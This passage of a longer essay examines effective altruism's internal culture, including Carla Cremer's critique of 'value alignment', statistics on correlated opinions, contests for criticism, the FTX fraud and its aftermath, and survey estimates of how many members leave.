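Members call someone who shares EA's aims and ways of thinking "value-aligned". Cremer found no clear definition of the term in the writings of the main organisations. It could mean supporting EA, working on the right problems or having the right general outlook. She understood its appeal, since a team gets little done if it has to keep debating whether the scientific method works. But people who agree on the basics are also likely to share assumptions that none of them has examined.

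She described a cycle, which runs roughly like this:

1. A few leaders with similar backgrounds run the main organisations and decide whom to hire and fund.
2. They prefer people who share their outlook. Some of those people move from one organisation to another, or from receiving grants to awarding them.
3. Other members take the leaders' positions as a sign of great intelligence and trust their conclusions. A member who is puzzled by a decision can't tell whether the leader is wrong or whether they have missed something, and may look slow if they ask.
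4. Newcomers who already think this way feel at home and apply for jobs. Others leave or never join, so the next leaders hear even less disagreement.

This can happen without bad intentions, and prestige contributes to it. In Cremer's experience, a job at a central organisation had more prestige than earning to give, and AI safety had the most of any cause, because members considered it the hardest problem and thought it needed the cleverest people. Leading members also met each year at an invitation-only "leaders forum" and published little about what they decided there. So the people who controlled the money also had great influence over what members admired.

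Surveys supported Cremer on one point, that effective altruists mostly shared the same moral outlook. In 2019, 81% of them favoured consequentialism, the view that only the outcomes of an act make it right or wrong, compared with 23% of philosophers in another survey. Only 3% favoured deontology, which says that some duties hold whatever the outcome, compared with 25% of philosophers. EA as a set of ideas may still be much broader than utilitarianism, as Ord and MacAskill had said. The surveys don't show whether people changed their views to fit in or joined because they already held them.

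The rest of the cycle was Cremer's own impression, and she admitted she didn't know how widespread it was. She asked the movement to define value alignment and then measure it. One reader shared her dislike of hero worship but thought some of her examples were weak. She had cited people telling MacAskill they were longtime fans of his work, which is a normal thing to say to an author.

The movement's public disagreements also count against a strict orthodoxy. Karnofsky rejected MIRI's arguments for years and still rose to run the largest funder. Many of the most engaged members ranked other causes above the long-term ones. Cremer could answer that these people disagree about which cause should take priority, but nearly all accept comparing causes by expected value. She thought members welcomed disagreement about priorities but grew uneasy when someone questioned the method of comparison.

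### When a hundred people know as much as two

Shared assumptions are especially misleading when people count opinions. Suppose a respected researcher estimates a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe, and ten people who trust the researcher adopt roughly the same figure. A newcomer who asks around hears eleven estimates near 20% and takes them for strong evidence, although only one person has worked on the question. The researcher hears that everybody agrees and may become more confident too.

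A formula from statistics gives an idea of how much information such a group has. Say that *n* people each estimate a number, with errors of the same typical size. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of all the estimates is then as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

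n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 people and a correlation of 0.5:

100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.5) = 100 ÷ 50.5 ≈ 2

So 100 people provide about as much information as two independent ones. Recruiting 900 more hardly helps, since 1,000 ÷ 500.5 is also about 2. If the correlation fell to 0.1, the original 100 would provide as much information as about nine independent people.

The 0.5 is an invented figure for illustration, and nobody knows the real correlation among effective altruists. Agreement doesn't prove that errors are correlated, because people also agree when they are all correct. People who read the same books can also make the same mistakes without deferring to anyone.

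There is still a good case for some deference. Nobody has time to study malaria, pandemics and machine learning in depth, so everybody has to trust someone. Suppose a researcher's average squared error, a measure that gives large errors more weight, is a tenth of a newcomer's. A newcomer who adopts the researcher's view immediately becomes much more accurate.

Thinking for yourself helps the group only if you are likely to make different mistakes from everyone else. Suppose the researcher's answer has a tenth of the squared error of one newcomer's. If 100 newcomers each worked out their own answer and their errors were unrelated, their average would have a hundredth of one newcomer's squared error, ten times less than the researcher's. But if their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average would have about half of one newcomer's squared error, five times more than the researcher's. A movement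 of people with similar degrees and similar reading lists may therefore be better off listening to its best-informed member.

Members could get most of both benefits by acting on an expert's opinion while telling others their own conclusions. The harm comes when people repeat an opinion without saying where they got it.

It also matters which experts members defer to. Cremer thought members trusted their own leaders most, then one another, and then academics. Later critics pointed out that members cited Stuart Russell's standing when he warned about AI, but ignored equally eminent climate scientists who gave similar warnings about their own field. If the critics are right, members were deferring to experts who agreed with them, which is the least informative kind of deference.

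### Dependence on a few funders

The next year Cremer tested the movement's tolerance of criticism by writing *Democratising Risk* (2021) with Luke Kemp, another researcher on existential risk. The paper criticised their field's dominant method, which they called the "techno-utopian approach". This approach defines an existential catastrophe partly as the loss of a technologically advanced future, then lists hazards such as AI and engineered pandemics, estimates a probability for each and works on them separately. Researchers who study ordinary disasters stopped concentrating on hazards in this way decades ago. They now also study what makes people vulnerable, because an earthquake, for example, kills far more people where houses are badly built. Cremer and Kemp also argued that decisions about risks that threaten everybody should be more democratic.

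When they released the paper, Cremer published an account of how colleagues had reacted to it. More than 20 people had reviewed it, about half chosen because they were likely to be sceptical, and the published text was version 28. Many of the reviewers in the movement had argued courteously and improved the paper. Others accused the pair of bad intentions. Some said the paper was unnecessary because the field already welcomed criticism, and then tried to stop its publication. Cremer said the two had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors". Several people thanked them privately and asked not to be named.

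According to Cremer, senior scholars feared that criticism of EA's central figures would make it impossible to get money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. She didn't know whether the fear was justified, but it could have suppressed criticism either way. An institute that depends on one or two funders has to guess what will offend them, and if it guesses wrong, its whole staff may lose their salaries. A cautious director will discourage a critical paper even if the funder would have welcomed it. The funder then hears little criticism and can't tell how much people have held back.

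This is the best-documented account of pressure on a critic in the movement, because two people risked their reputations by putting their names to it. But it comes from only one side, concerns one paper, and provides no evidence that any funder punished anyone.

MacAskill replied while on holiday, after skimming the paper. He said it pained him that people had discouraged its authors and made them worry about money, and he offered to fund serious criticism of EA or longtermism, or to help in other ways. Readers praised him for the reply. His offer was generous, but a critic who accepted funding would still depend on money from the movement's leaders.

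### Prizes for criticism

A few months later, *Announcing a contest EA criticism and red teaming* invited all critics of the movement to compete for $100,000 in prizes, with $20,000 for each winner and a deadline of 1 September 2022. ("Red teaming" means attacking your own side's plans to find the weaknesses.) The judges received 341 entries and awarded $120,000 to 31 of them.

The largest award, $25,000, went to Alex Bates, who had rebuilt GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model and criticised it for including too little analysis of uncertainty. Jennifer Lin received $20,000 for challenging an influential forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, and Lukas Gloor received the same amount for a new approach to population ethics, the study of how to value people who might or might not exist. The judges also gave $5,000 to an anonymous critic of CEA's community building. Several judges had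 links to CEA, and those with inside knowledge of an organisation stood aside when the panel assessed criticism of it.

A sceptical member later observed that most of the winners accepted effective altruism's aims and helped it to pursue them more accurately, rather than really criticising it. The prizes partly support this. The top two groups of winners shared $100,000, but the judges classed only two of their entries as broad criticism of the movement, and those two received $10,000 between them.

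In one losing entry, a writer who used a pseudonym for fear of harming their career warned that the movement was not above conflicts of interest and should be wary of money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried. His exchange, FTX, collapsed about two months after the contest deadline. The contest was meant to find such warnings beforehand, though it is easier to pick the right one out of 310 losing entries with hindsight.

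One judge, who read 170 entries, found dozens of new points but said that most people repeated the same criticisms, some of which dated from 2011. This might mean that the movement ignored its critics, or that critics don't read each other.

Scott Alexander thought the movement liked criticism too much. In *Criticism of criticism of criticism*, published in July 2022, he noted that a careful post by a leading member typically got 25 to 50 votes on the EA Forum, whereas an attack on the movement's approach to foreign aid had got 389. But he thought members liked general criticism much more than specific criticism. He had seen the same thing in psychiatry, his own profession, where people will cheerfully agree that their field is systemically racist but are offended if you ask why they prescribe one form of ketamine for depression instead of another. The question about ketamine implies that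 the psychiatrist being asked is failing patients and ought to do something about it, whereas the complaint about racism accuses nobody in particular.

Alexander's general example from EA was a post that accused members of being too individualistic. He could have predicted its conclusion, and he couldn't think of anybody who would lose standing if it were right. His specific example was an analysis of roughly $200 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on criminal justice reform. It argued that the programme had done much less good than the funder's other work, and that the staff should have noticed sooner. Replies were polite, but he sensed that it had upset people, who disputed the arithmetic and asked whether it was fair to the individuals responsible. He thought a hundred complaints like this would do more to reveal a deeper fault than any number of calls for a new way of thinking,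 much as astronomers found a flaw in Newton's theory of gravity from a tiny error in its predictions for Mercury.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz took the other side in *Criticism of EA criticism contest*, though he began by praising the organisers for paying for public criticism. Alexander said in a follow-up (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022) that he had written his essay because he knew somebody would argue the opposite, that organisations accept specific criticism to avoid fundamental criticism.

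The known cases don't fit either theory neatly. The criminal justice analysis was specific, and the judges awarded it $5,000. *Democratising Risk* was very general, and Cremer and Kemp lost friends over it. Identifiable people stood to lose from both. Cremer and Kemp questioned the work of prominent scholars and alarmed colleagues who relied on the same funders, whereas saying that effective altruists are too individualistic doesn't threaten anyone's grant. So Alexander seems to have been right about what provokes people, but a sweeping criticism can provoke them too if it threatens someone's work or income.

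### *Doing EA Better*

In January 2023, about ten members, most of whom worked on existential risk, anonymously published *Doing EA Better*, the longest of these criticisms. It ran to over 20,000 words, and they had drafted most of it before FTX collapsed. They said they were committed to the movement and feared they would lose jobs, grants and invitations to events if they signed it.

Their criticism of value alignment went further than Cremer's. In their view, people who call a colleague "value-aligned" mean that the colleague accepts a whole set of ideas, including longtermism, utilitarianism and the practice of putting a probability on everything. Somebody could want to do the most good and still reject nearly all of these ideas.

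They also explained why applicants might think it safer to leave out anything heretical, even though funders had said they welcomed disagreement and the group believed they meant it. Applicants see few serious critics among the people who get grants. They also see that the grantmakers hold similar opinions and know one another, so a bad impression with one might spread to the rest.

One of their charges is easy to check. The EA Forum gives long-standing, popular users more powerful votes, and some counted for 10 or even 16 times as much as a newcomer's. The forum also hid comments whose score fell too low. Say that 13 new users approve of a comment and two established users each take off nine points:

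13 − (2 × 9) = −5

The comment now has a score of −5, although 13 of 15 people liked it. The group proposed giving each person one vote. The forum does give established users' votes more weight, but they can use it to promote criticism as well as to bury it, and several of the forum's most popular posts were critical. This one also did well, with a score of 270 and 384 comments listed on *Community epistemic health*, one of the forum's index pages.

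Many who replied, there or under later extracts, were unconvinced. Several asked for an example of an excellent fundamental criticism that the movement had ignored. The group mentioned *Democratising Risk* and the entry about cryptocurrency money, but also argued that it couldn't point to criticism people had been too afraid to write. That is true, but it makes the charge very hard to test, because a lack of criticism can then be taken as support for it, while published criticism hardly counts against it. An anonymous survey of grant applicants would provide better evidence than either side had.

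Other replies gave explanations other than fear. Some members had read anti-capitalist criticism of EA and thought the arguments were bad. One asked how any movement could be expected to give enthusiastic funding to people who call it morally corrupt. A critic who had written under a pseudonym said they would have done so even if the money had been spread among more funders. A reader who knew charities and academia had found people there far quicker to take offence than people in EA. If that is typical, EA's failing is a common one, though it matters more in a movement that makes such confident judgments about humanity's future.

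The group's proposals included awarding some grants by lottery. A funder would reject the obviously bad applications and then draw the winners at random, so that applicants would have less reason to please anyone. Cremer had suggested reforms of her own, and the podcast Critiques of EA (2023) discussed how to make the movement's decisions more democratic. The podcast's notes point listeners to a reply titled "The EA community does not own its donors' money". Moskovitz and Tuna are indeed entitled to spend their fortune as they like. But a donor who wants to do the most good has a self-interested reason to pay for independent criticism, because otherwise some of the money will go on mistakes that grantees noticed but did not report.

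### The cult charge

Students had been calling EA a cult for years, sometimes without having been to a meeting. Émile Torres, who wrote the TESCREAL critique with Gebru, makes the same charge with a former insider's knowledge. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) recalls that a colleague at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk called the movement "the devil" in 2019. Torres strongly disagreed at the time but came to agree within months, and now calls it "a dangerous cult", a claim Torres had already defended at length in December 2025.

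Much of the 2026 essay is about hypocrisy. Torres compares EA's leaders to televangelists who preach one way of life and live another. For instance, MacAskill told a television audience that he gave away half his income. According to Torres, he didn't mention that wealthy supporters had provided up to $10 million to promote the book he was there to discuss, or that he had celebrated its release at a restaurant where dinner cost $438 a head. Torres attributes the $10 million figure to a whistleblower at a public relations firm.

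A man can give away half his income and live modestly while others pay to promote his book. The dinner is harder to reconcile with a movement whose members ask what else the money could have done. But even if every accusation of this kind is true, it shows hypocrisy rather than a cult, a word that usually suggests a group that controls its members' lives, cuts them off from outsiders and punishes them for leaving.

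Some of what members have described suggests a cult, such as the student groups' retreats and shared housing, and the friends Cremer lost over a paper. But no leader gives orders that members must obey, and the movement has given $120,000 to its critics, which few cults do.

*The Strange Shortage of Moral Optimizers* expresses puzzlement at people who say they share EA's values but dismiss the movement as cultish. In its author's experience, EA Forum users are very welcoming to critics who explain in good faith how members could better meet their own standards. That is a fair answer to the claim that members can't bear criticism, but it is little evidence of how they treat someone who rejects those standards.

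How hard it is to leave is a better test than the price of dinner. Someone who gives 10% of their income and reads the forum can just stop. Leaving is much harder for someone whose employer, housemates and closest friends all belong to the movement, because they may lose all of them by changing their mind. A minority of members are in that position, but they include many of the people who ran the movement's organisations and decided where its money went.

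## The collapse of FTX and the scandals of 2022 and 2023

In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was helping decide where the movement's money went while stealing from his customers. When FTX collapsed that November, members had to ask why so many careful people had trusted him and whether their own ideas had helped cause the fraud.

### From a lunch to a trading firm

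MacAskill recalled in a 2024 Clearer Thinking podcast interview, *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?*, that he met Bankman-Fried for lunch in 2012, before giving a careers talk at Harvard or MIT. Bankman-Fried, then a student at MIT, had been active on a utilitarian forum and cared mostly about animals in factory farms. He was considering politics, journalism or earning to give. Six months later he told MacAskill that he had an internship at Jane Street, a trading firm. This impressed MacAskill, who was used to people who agreed with him and then did nothing. Sequoia Capital's *FTX CEO SBF wants to fix crypto and everything else*, a profile from one of FTX's investors, gives the same account of the lunch.

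In the autumn of 2017 Bankman-Fried and Tara Mac Aulay, who had run CEA, started a cryptocurrency trading firm called Alameda Research. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (March 2023) reports that nearly all the early staff were effective altruists and that the founders planned to give away half the profits. It also reports that one EA donor invested $6 million and Jaan Tallinn lent $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency Ether.

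Within months the managers were losing track of the money. A former engineer told TIME that the firm had no clear record of its trades and that Bankman-Fried kept pushing for more of them. In April 2018 four executives offered to buy him out and threatened to quit if he refused. In their planning document, they accused him of misreporting numbers and warned, "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain." He refused, and they left along with about half of the 30 employees.

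### What the leaders heard

Around the time of the walkout, Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to MacAskill, Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, who later ran Bankman-Fried's charitable fund. Four people told TIME about these conversations. Nobody claims to have warned of a specific crime, and prosecutors dated the start of the fraud to 2019. *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, by a former Alameda employee, points out that people who left before FTX existed could not have witnessed how it later dealt with Alameda.

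MacAskill gave his side a year later in *Personal reflections on FTX* (MacAskill, 2024). He remembered hearing that Bankman-Fried was reckless, managed people badly and preferred to double down rather than accept a lower return. A reader asked why he had not listed dishonesty, which TIME's sources had stressed. The engineer also said that MacAskill had "basically threatened" Mac Aulay on the phone. MacAskill said that he did not remember threatening anyone, and that the person concerned did not think he had meant to intimidate them.

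By late 2021 he no longer saw the walkout as a reason for concern. The people who left had predicted that Alameda would fail, but it had thrived, and leading investment firms had backed FTX. Some of those who left now traded on FTX or took grants from its fund. One of them later wrote that he had "conceded epistemic defeat" because his gloomy predictions had turned out so wrong.

This explains why the warnings faded. But while Alameda's success disproved the prediction that it would fail, it was no evidence that Bankman-Fried had stopped misleading people. Another reader of *Personal reflections on FTX* thought the former colleagues' return to FTX meant nothing, since staying on good terms with it kept people close to a great deal of money.

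A few members did expect trouble. One had written down a 10% annual chance that FTX's customers would lose funds, and lowered it to 5% in March 2022. This member was thinking of hackers and bad investments, not fraud, and still lost some savings in the bankruptcy. But even a steady 5% a year adds up over a three-year grant:

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

A charity can keep a reserve against a risk of that size without suspecting a donor of fraud. Forecasters on the website Metaculus were more confident and put the chance of a default on customer funds that year at 1.3%.

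### The Future Fund

In early 2021 MacAskill got back in touch with Bankman-Fried, by then a billionaire, to ask whether he still meant to give his money away. Bankman-Fried said he did. In February 2022 his foundation launched the Future Fund, with Beckstead in charge and MacAskill as an unpaid adviser. *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) promised at least $100 million that year for improving humanity's long-term prospects and said the fund could spend up to $1 billion. Bankman-Fried's colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, who had also made major contributions to the fund, later pleaded guilty to fraud.

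In its first update on the EA Forum, in June, the fund said its main aim was to test new ways of giving money away. It had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. It gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. They chose 60 of its 76 AI grants. The AI grants totaled $20 million, an average of about $263,000, which was less than the fund spent on the EA movement itself ($34 million) or on protection from pandemics and other catastrophes ($30 million).

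TIME puts the fund's final total at more than $160 million. The EA Forum's *Future Fund* puts it at around $100 million, but the higher figure fits the fund's own accounts better, because in June the fund expected to add another $25 million soon. About $33 million went to organisations connected to MacAskill, including CEA.

FTX's $500 million stake in Anthropic was separate from the fund and cost 25 times what the fund had given to AI projects by June.

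### The fraud

An exchange such as FTX should hold its customers' money until they trade with it or withdraw it. A bank, by contrast, lends out most of its deposits, so it can run short if everybody wants their money back at once. Bankman-Fried told customers that FTX held their money, but he was moving billions of dollars out for his own use and falsifying records to hide it. Customers still saw their full balances on the screen after the money was gone.

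In early November 2022 someone leaked Alameda's balance sheet. Customers lost confidence and tried to withdraw their deposits, but FTX couldn't pay them and filed for bankruptcy within days. More than a million people could not get their money out, according to MacAskill, and some had kept most of their savings there. At the sentencing, Judge Lewis Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders.

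A jury found Bankman-Fried guilty on all seven counts in November 2023, and Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024. Kaplan denied his request for a new trial in April 2026 (White, *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal*), and an appeals court upheld the conviction in June. The judges wrote that he had used FTX "as his own personal piggy bank", spending customers' money on property, political contributions and investments (AP, 2026). He had applied for a presidential pardon a few days before the ruling (Washington Examiner, *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried*, 2026). *The Altruists*, a Netflix series about FTX, renewed interest in the story that November, and Mental Floss' *What Is Effective Altruism?* (2026) explained the movement to the show's viewers.

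### Who got their money back

Cryptocurrency prices recovered, and FTX's new managers found missing assets. In March 2024 they also sold more than $880 million of shares in Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025). By October they had at least $12.6 billion to distribute, DL News reported. But they valued each customer's claim at the prices of 11 November 2022. If a coin was worth $100 that day and $400 when the payment arrived, its owner had a claim to $100. Judge Kaplan refused to give Bankman-Fried any credit for money that customers might recover.

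The people running the Future Fund resigned, and it shut down. MacAskill said dozens of projects had to change their plans because they could not use money they had received or been counting on. Some grantees feared having to repay their grants, since the managers of a bankrupt company can demand back money it gave away and use it to repay creditors.

The largest known repayment came from two linked charities, one British and one American, that housed CEA, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. They returned $26,786,503, which Effective Ventures' *EV updates* described as everything they had received from FTX in 2022. FTX's lawyers said in a court filing that suing many of the smaller recipients would cost more than it was worth. A commenter found the filing and cited it in a forum thread started by Habryka, who runs LessWrong.

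### What members thought in December 2022

The annual EA Survey was already under way when FTX collapsed. Rethink Priorities and CEA added questions about the crisis and sent them separately to people who had already finished. In all, 1,312 people answered the questions in December. They rated their current satisfaction with the community out of ten and, from memory, their satisfaction at the start of November. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports that average satisfaction fell by 0.54 points and the median fell from 8 to 7.

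Satisfaction fell only slightly after one of the largest frauds in history, but trust suffered more. The crisis gave 58% of respondents concerns about the movement's central organisations, 55% about its community and norms, and 48% about the leaders of those organisations. Thirty-one per cent had lost substantial trust in EA's public figures or leadership, excluding anyone at FTX or Alameda. Only 25% had new concerns about EA's principles. Forty-seven per cent thought the community had responded well and 21% thought it hadn't, but 38% were less likely to associate themselves with EA in public.

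The most engaged members worried more than others about the organisations and their leaders. People who favoured long-term causes, which FTX had funded most generously, worried less.

Rethink Priorities acknowledged that people whom the crisis hurt badly might have been especially keen to answer, or might have left the movement without answering. It isn't possible to tell which effect was larger. A little over a third of the 3,567 people who took the main survey answered the questions about FTX. If the rest had lost trust in leaders at half the rate of those who answered, the figure for the whole survey would be about 21%. If they had lost it at twice the rate, it would be about 51%. Neither figure includes people who had already stopped taking the survey. Respondents also had to remember how they felt before the crisis, and anger at FTX may have affected their memories.

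### Other blows to trust

Rethink Priorities closed the survey on 1 January 2023, so it missed most of what came next.

Critics were already attacking the purchase of Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford. Effective Ventures had bought it for about £15 million, with a grant from Open Philanthropy, to host conferences. Defenders of the purchase said that owning a venue would cost less than renting one, and that the charity could sell the house later. The purchase may have been financially defensible, but many members had joined a movement that asked people to give up luxuries. Effective Ventures put the house up for sale in 2024.

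In January 2023 Nick Bostrom apologised for a 1996 email to a mailing list in which he had used a racial slur and claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. He called the email disgusting and said it did not represent his views. Many readers found the apology inadequate because he didn't plainly reject the claim about intelligence. In August, Bostrom said an Oxford inquiry had judged his apology sincere and had not found him to be racist.

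The next month several women told TIME that the movement had a toxic culture of sexual harassment and abuse. CEA's staff replied that they had already acted on some of the cases, for instance by keeping accused men away from its events. A trustee of Effective Ventures said he was the man in one of the accounts, apologised and resigned.

Then in September Ben Pace, who worked on LessWrong, published complaints from two former staff of Nonlinear, a small organisation that supported AI safety projects. They said its founders had paid them little and intimidated them while they all lived and travelled together. The founders denied most of this in a very long reply that December, and said Pace had refused to wait a week for their evidence. Readers never agreed on who was right. Such disputes are much harder to resolve when employees live with their employers.

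### Did the ideas cause the fraud?

Some critics blame the way effective altruists reason about risk. Bankman-Fried once said, more or less, that he would bet the whole world on a gamble with a slightly positive expected value. Suppose that he has a 51% chance of doubling everything and a 49% chance of losing it all. Each bet multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so a person who looks only at expected value should take it, and then take the next. After ten bets:

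- Expected value: 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22, a gain of 22%
- Chance of having anything left: 0.51¹⁰ ≈ 0.12%, or about 1 in 840

Most people would stop long before the tenth bet, because a second billion dollars adds little to a comfortable life. A donor has less reason to stop, since a second billion can help about as many people as the first. So altruism might make someone more willing to gamble, but FTX's customers never agreed to let Bankman-Fried gamble with their money.

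MacAskill had feared that the trial would reveal a spreadsheet headed "cost-benefit analysis of fraud". The details he learned led him to conclude that Bankman-Fried hadn't carefully planned the fraud. He cited research by Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School, who found that white-collar criminals seldom weigh costs and benefits and often act without much thought. He also argued that the fraud was a terrible choice by utilitarian standards. That is true, but Bankman-Fried could have misjudged the odds and still thought he was maximising expected value. MacAskill conceded that carelessness about risk might have contributed, as might a feeling that doing so much good excused other things.

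A commenter on *Personal reflections on FTX* claimed that effective altruists make up about a millionth of the world's population but had committed over 10% of the largest financial frauds of all time. The 10% figure depends almost entirely on one case and on how many frauds count as the largest.

Others see EA as a victim. One member, who had worked for a multinational company for 20 years, urged the movement to tell the public that Bankman-Fried had defrauded it, like everyone else. He fooled people with more money at stake and more experience of finance. The writer Michael Lewis followed him for a book and saw no sign of the fraud, and FTX employees outside the inner circle kept large sums on the exchange.

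Unlike the investors who backed FTX in 2021, effective altruists had sent Bankman-Fried staff and start-up money for Alameda, and MacAskill and Beckstead had heard from colleagues who refused to work with him. When Elon Musk asked MacAskill in 2022 whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill answered, "Very much so!" The movement's practical help to Bankman-Fried is well documented, but claims about how its ideas influenced his decision to steal are mostly guesswork. MacAskill came to think that he had been too quick to trust people because they seemed to be "part of the EA team". He had treated shared values as evidence of honesty, the danger Cremer had warned about in organisations that hire people for their agreement.

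### Inquiries and reforms

Effective Ventures hired a law firm, Mintz, to investigate its relationship with FTX. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and finished in September 2023. They found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. The charity did not publish the report, saying that this could expose people who had spoken in confidence and give up legal protections. The summary of the findings doesn't settle whether the charity's leaders should have acted on what they heard in 2018. Britain's Charity Commission ran a separate investigation, according to Protos' *FTX-funded charity Effective Ventures agrees to return donations*.

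The inquiry also kept people quiet. MacAskill had a post ready in March 2023, but Mintz opposed it so strongly that MacAskill believed the firm might resign if he published it. Members waited more than a year for his account. One reader complained that the movement had stayed silent, as an ordinary company would in a crisis, but had not taken the other usual step of quickly removing everyone close to the scandal.

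Effective Ventures hired more in-house lawyers, tightened its checks on donors and changed how its two charities worked together. It also decided to break up over one to two years, so that CEA, 80,000 Hours and its other projects would each have their own board and staff. MacAskill had been a trustee of Effective Ventures while advising the Future Fund, and after the collapse he found that each role made it harder to speak or act in the other. He said he would stay off boards for a while.

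He also wanted members to follow ordinary rules more strictly than other people. If everybody drives at 35 miles an hour in a 30 zone, he suggested, effective altruists should now drive at 30. The member who had estimated the risk of collapse disagreed, arguing that Bankman-Fried had been doing 60 and that the people who noticed had failed to stop him. In this view, effective altruists needed the courage to challenge one another more than they needed to slow down.

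It was still unclear whose job it would be to check on major donors. Several readers had assumed that CEA's community health team did this, but the team was small and mostly dealt with personal disputes. Others thought Beckstead had been responsible, although he worked for the donor. Separate boards make it easier for one organisation to refuse money that another accepts, but only if it can afford to. With FTX gone, one commenter could name only one donor that Effective Ventures really depended on, Open Philanthropy.

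## How many members leave, and why

A month after FTX collapsed, nearly a third of the members who answered a survey said they had lost substantial trust in the movement's leaders. Nobody knows how many of them later left, because people join effective altruism without signing anything and most who leave don't announce it. Before the crisis, members' estimates of how many people leave within five years ranged from almost nobody to well over half, depending mostly on how involved those people were at the start.

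### Counting people who have gone

Giving What We Can is better placed than most to notice a departure, because its members make a definite promise and it checks on them about once a year. In 2014, according to Wildeford, in *EA Survey 2018*, it found that 1.7% of members left each year and another 4.7% went silent, meaning that it had not heard from them for two years. It put the share who stopped donating at 5.8% a year. Over five years, that gives:

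0.942⁵ ≈ 74% still donating

Most of the uncertainty is about whether the silent members still give. If they had all stopped giving, about 72% of members would remain after five years. If they were all still giving but ignoring their email, the figure would be 92%. Wildeford thought that even 74% was probably too high, because it is projected from a single year's losses.

The pledge covers only donations, so he also estimated how many people stayed in the wider movement. Anyone who took the EA Survey as a member in 2014 must have joined by then. About 1,500 people took it that year, yet in the 2018 survey only 885 people said they had joined in 2014 or earlier:

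885 ÷ 1,500 = 59%

He concluded from comparisons like this that about 60% of members were still involved after four to five years, which means roughly 11% left each year.

This method compares two groups of survey respondents and doesn't track individuals. Some of the 885 had joined by 2014 but didn't take that year's survey, which makes retention look higher than it was. Other people were still involved in 2018 but didn't take the survey that year, which makes retention look lower. There is no way to tell which error is larger.

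Wildeford tried to follow individuals by matching the encrypted email addresses that some of them had supplied. Of the members who gave an address in 2015, 16% used the same one in the 2017 survey and 15% in the 2018 survey. These low figures mainly reflect how seldom people fill in the survey twice with the same address. Only 27% of the 2017 group could be matched a year later. If 73% of members left every year, just 2% of the 2015 group would have remained by 2018, but 15% were matched.

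In 2020 Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours reviewed six estimates of how many members drop out, some of them unpublished. He counted people as having dropped out only if they had both stopped engaging with the community and stopped doing work that members generally consider valuable. Someone who cut ties with the community but kept a job in AI safety would not count. He did not assess whether people had good reasons for leaving.

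His best evidence was a list of 69 people who had attended a CEA weekend in 2014. Because the list was made at the time, he couldn't overlook people who had since left. He and his colleagues went through the names and judged that about ten had dropped out over the next six years. Only one of them had been among the weekend's 24 speakers.

Joey Savoie made another estimate by keeping track of 38 members he knew. Of the 16 who gave about half their income or did something equally demanding, seven had cut back after five years, but only about two had dropped out completely. Of the 22 who gave about a tenth of their income, 14 had stopped. The last column below spreads each group's losses evenly over the period.

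| People followed | Period | Share who left | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 speakers at CEA's 2014 weekend | 6 years | 4% | 0.7% |
| 17 early CEA staff and volunteers | 9 years | 18% | 2% |
| All 69 people at the 2014 weekend | 6 years | 14% | 3% |
| 16 members giving about half their income | 5 years | 12% | 3% |
| Giving What We Can members | 5 years (projected) | 26% | 6% |
| EA Survey respondents | 4–5 years | 40% | 11% |
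| 22 members giving about a tenth | 5 years | 64% | 18% |

Todd found no dropouts among about 27 people whose career changes 80,000 Hours counted among its greatest successes. But they had made those changes only about two years earlier on average. The group is also so small that if one in ten such people left within two years, there would be a 6% chance of finding no dropouts in it.

He thought the differences came mainly from social ties, since people whose friends and colleagues belong to the movement have more reasons to stay in it. His own guesses, which he called not especially robust, were that 10% of the 500 or so most dedicated and best-connected members would leave or cut back within five years. He put the figure at 20% for the 2,000 most engaged and 40% for people who had taken the pledge but did little else. He also expected people to leave less often the longer they had stayed.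 If the best-connected members lost 10% of their number in the first five years, 7% in the next five and 15% over the following twenty, about 71% would remain after thirty years:

0.90 × 0.93 × 0.85 ≈ 0.71

In *On being an EA for decades*, Hutchinson (2024) recalled an email exchange from 12 years earlier in which about ten friends, who were early members, pretended they had left the movement and explained why. They did this partly as a joke and partly to find ways to avoid leaving. When Hutchinson wrote, almost all of them were still devoting their time to helping others, and most were still supporting one another in doing so.

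These friends had built the movement, though, so they are a poor guide to other members. Todd warned that most members were under 35 and might drift away once they had children, and that EA had not yet been through a major public scandal, which came two years later when FTX collapsed. A researcher at Rethink Priorities has since said that the organization could not find anyone to fund more analysis of the movement's growth.

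Nor does a low dropout rate mean that people are content, since the most deeply involved members have the most to lose by leaving.

### Why the surveys look reassuring

Rethink Priorities regularly asks members to rate their satisfaction with the community out of ten. The average was 7.26 in 2020 and 7.16 in 2022, although people who answered after FTX collapsed averaged slightly under 7. It fell to 6.77 in December 2023 and rose to 7.11 in 2024.

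Satisfaction seems to have dipped and then recovered, but part of the dip may reflect who answered the December 2023 survey. It had only 398 respondents, and some found it through a forum post that also advertised a survey about harassment. Those respondents were less satisfied than the people Rethink Priorities had emailed.

People who leave can also raise the average. Suppose that 80 of 100 members rate the community 7.5 and the other 20 rate it 4:

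(80 × 7.5 + 20 × 4) ÷ 100 = 6.8

Now suppose that ten of the unhappy members leave:

(80 × 7.5 + 10 × 4) ÷ 90 ≈ 7.1

The average has gone up by about as much as it did between 2023 and 2024, and nobody is any happier.

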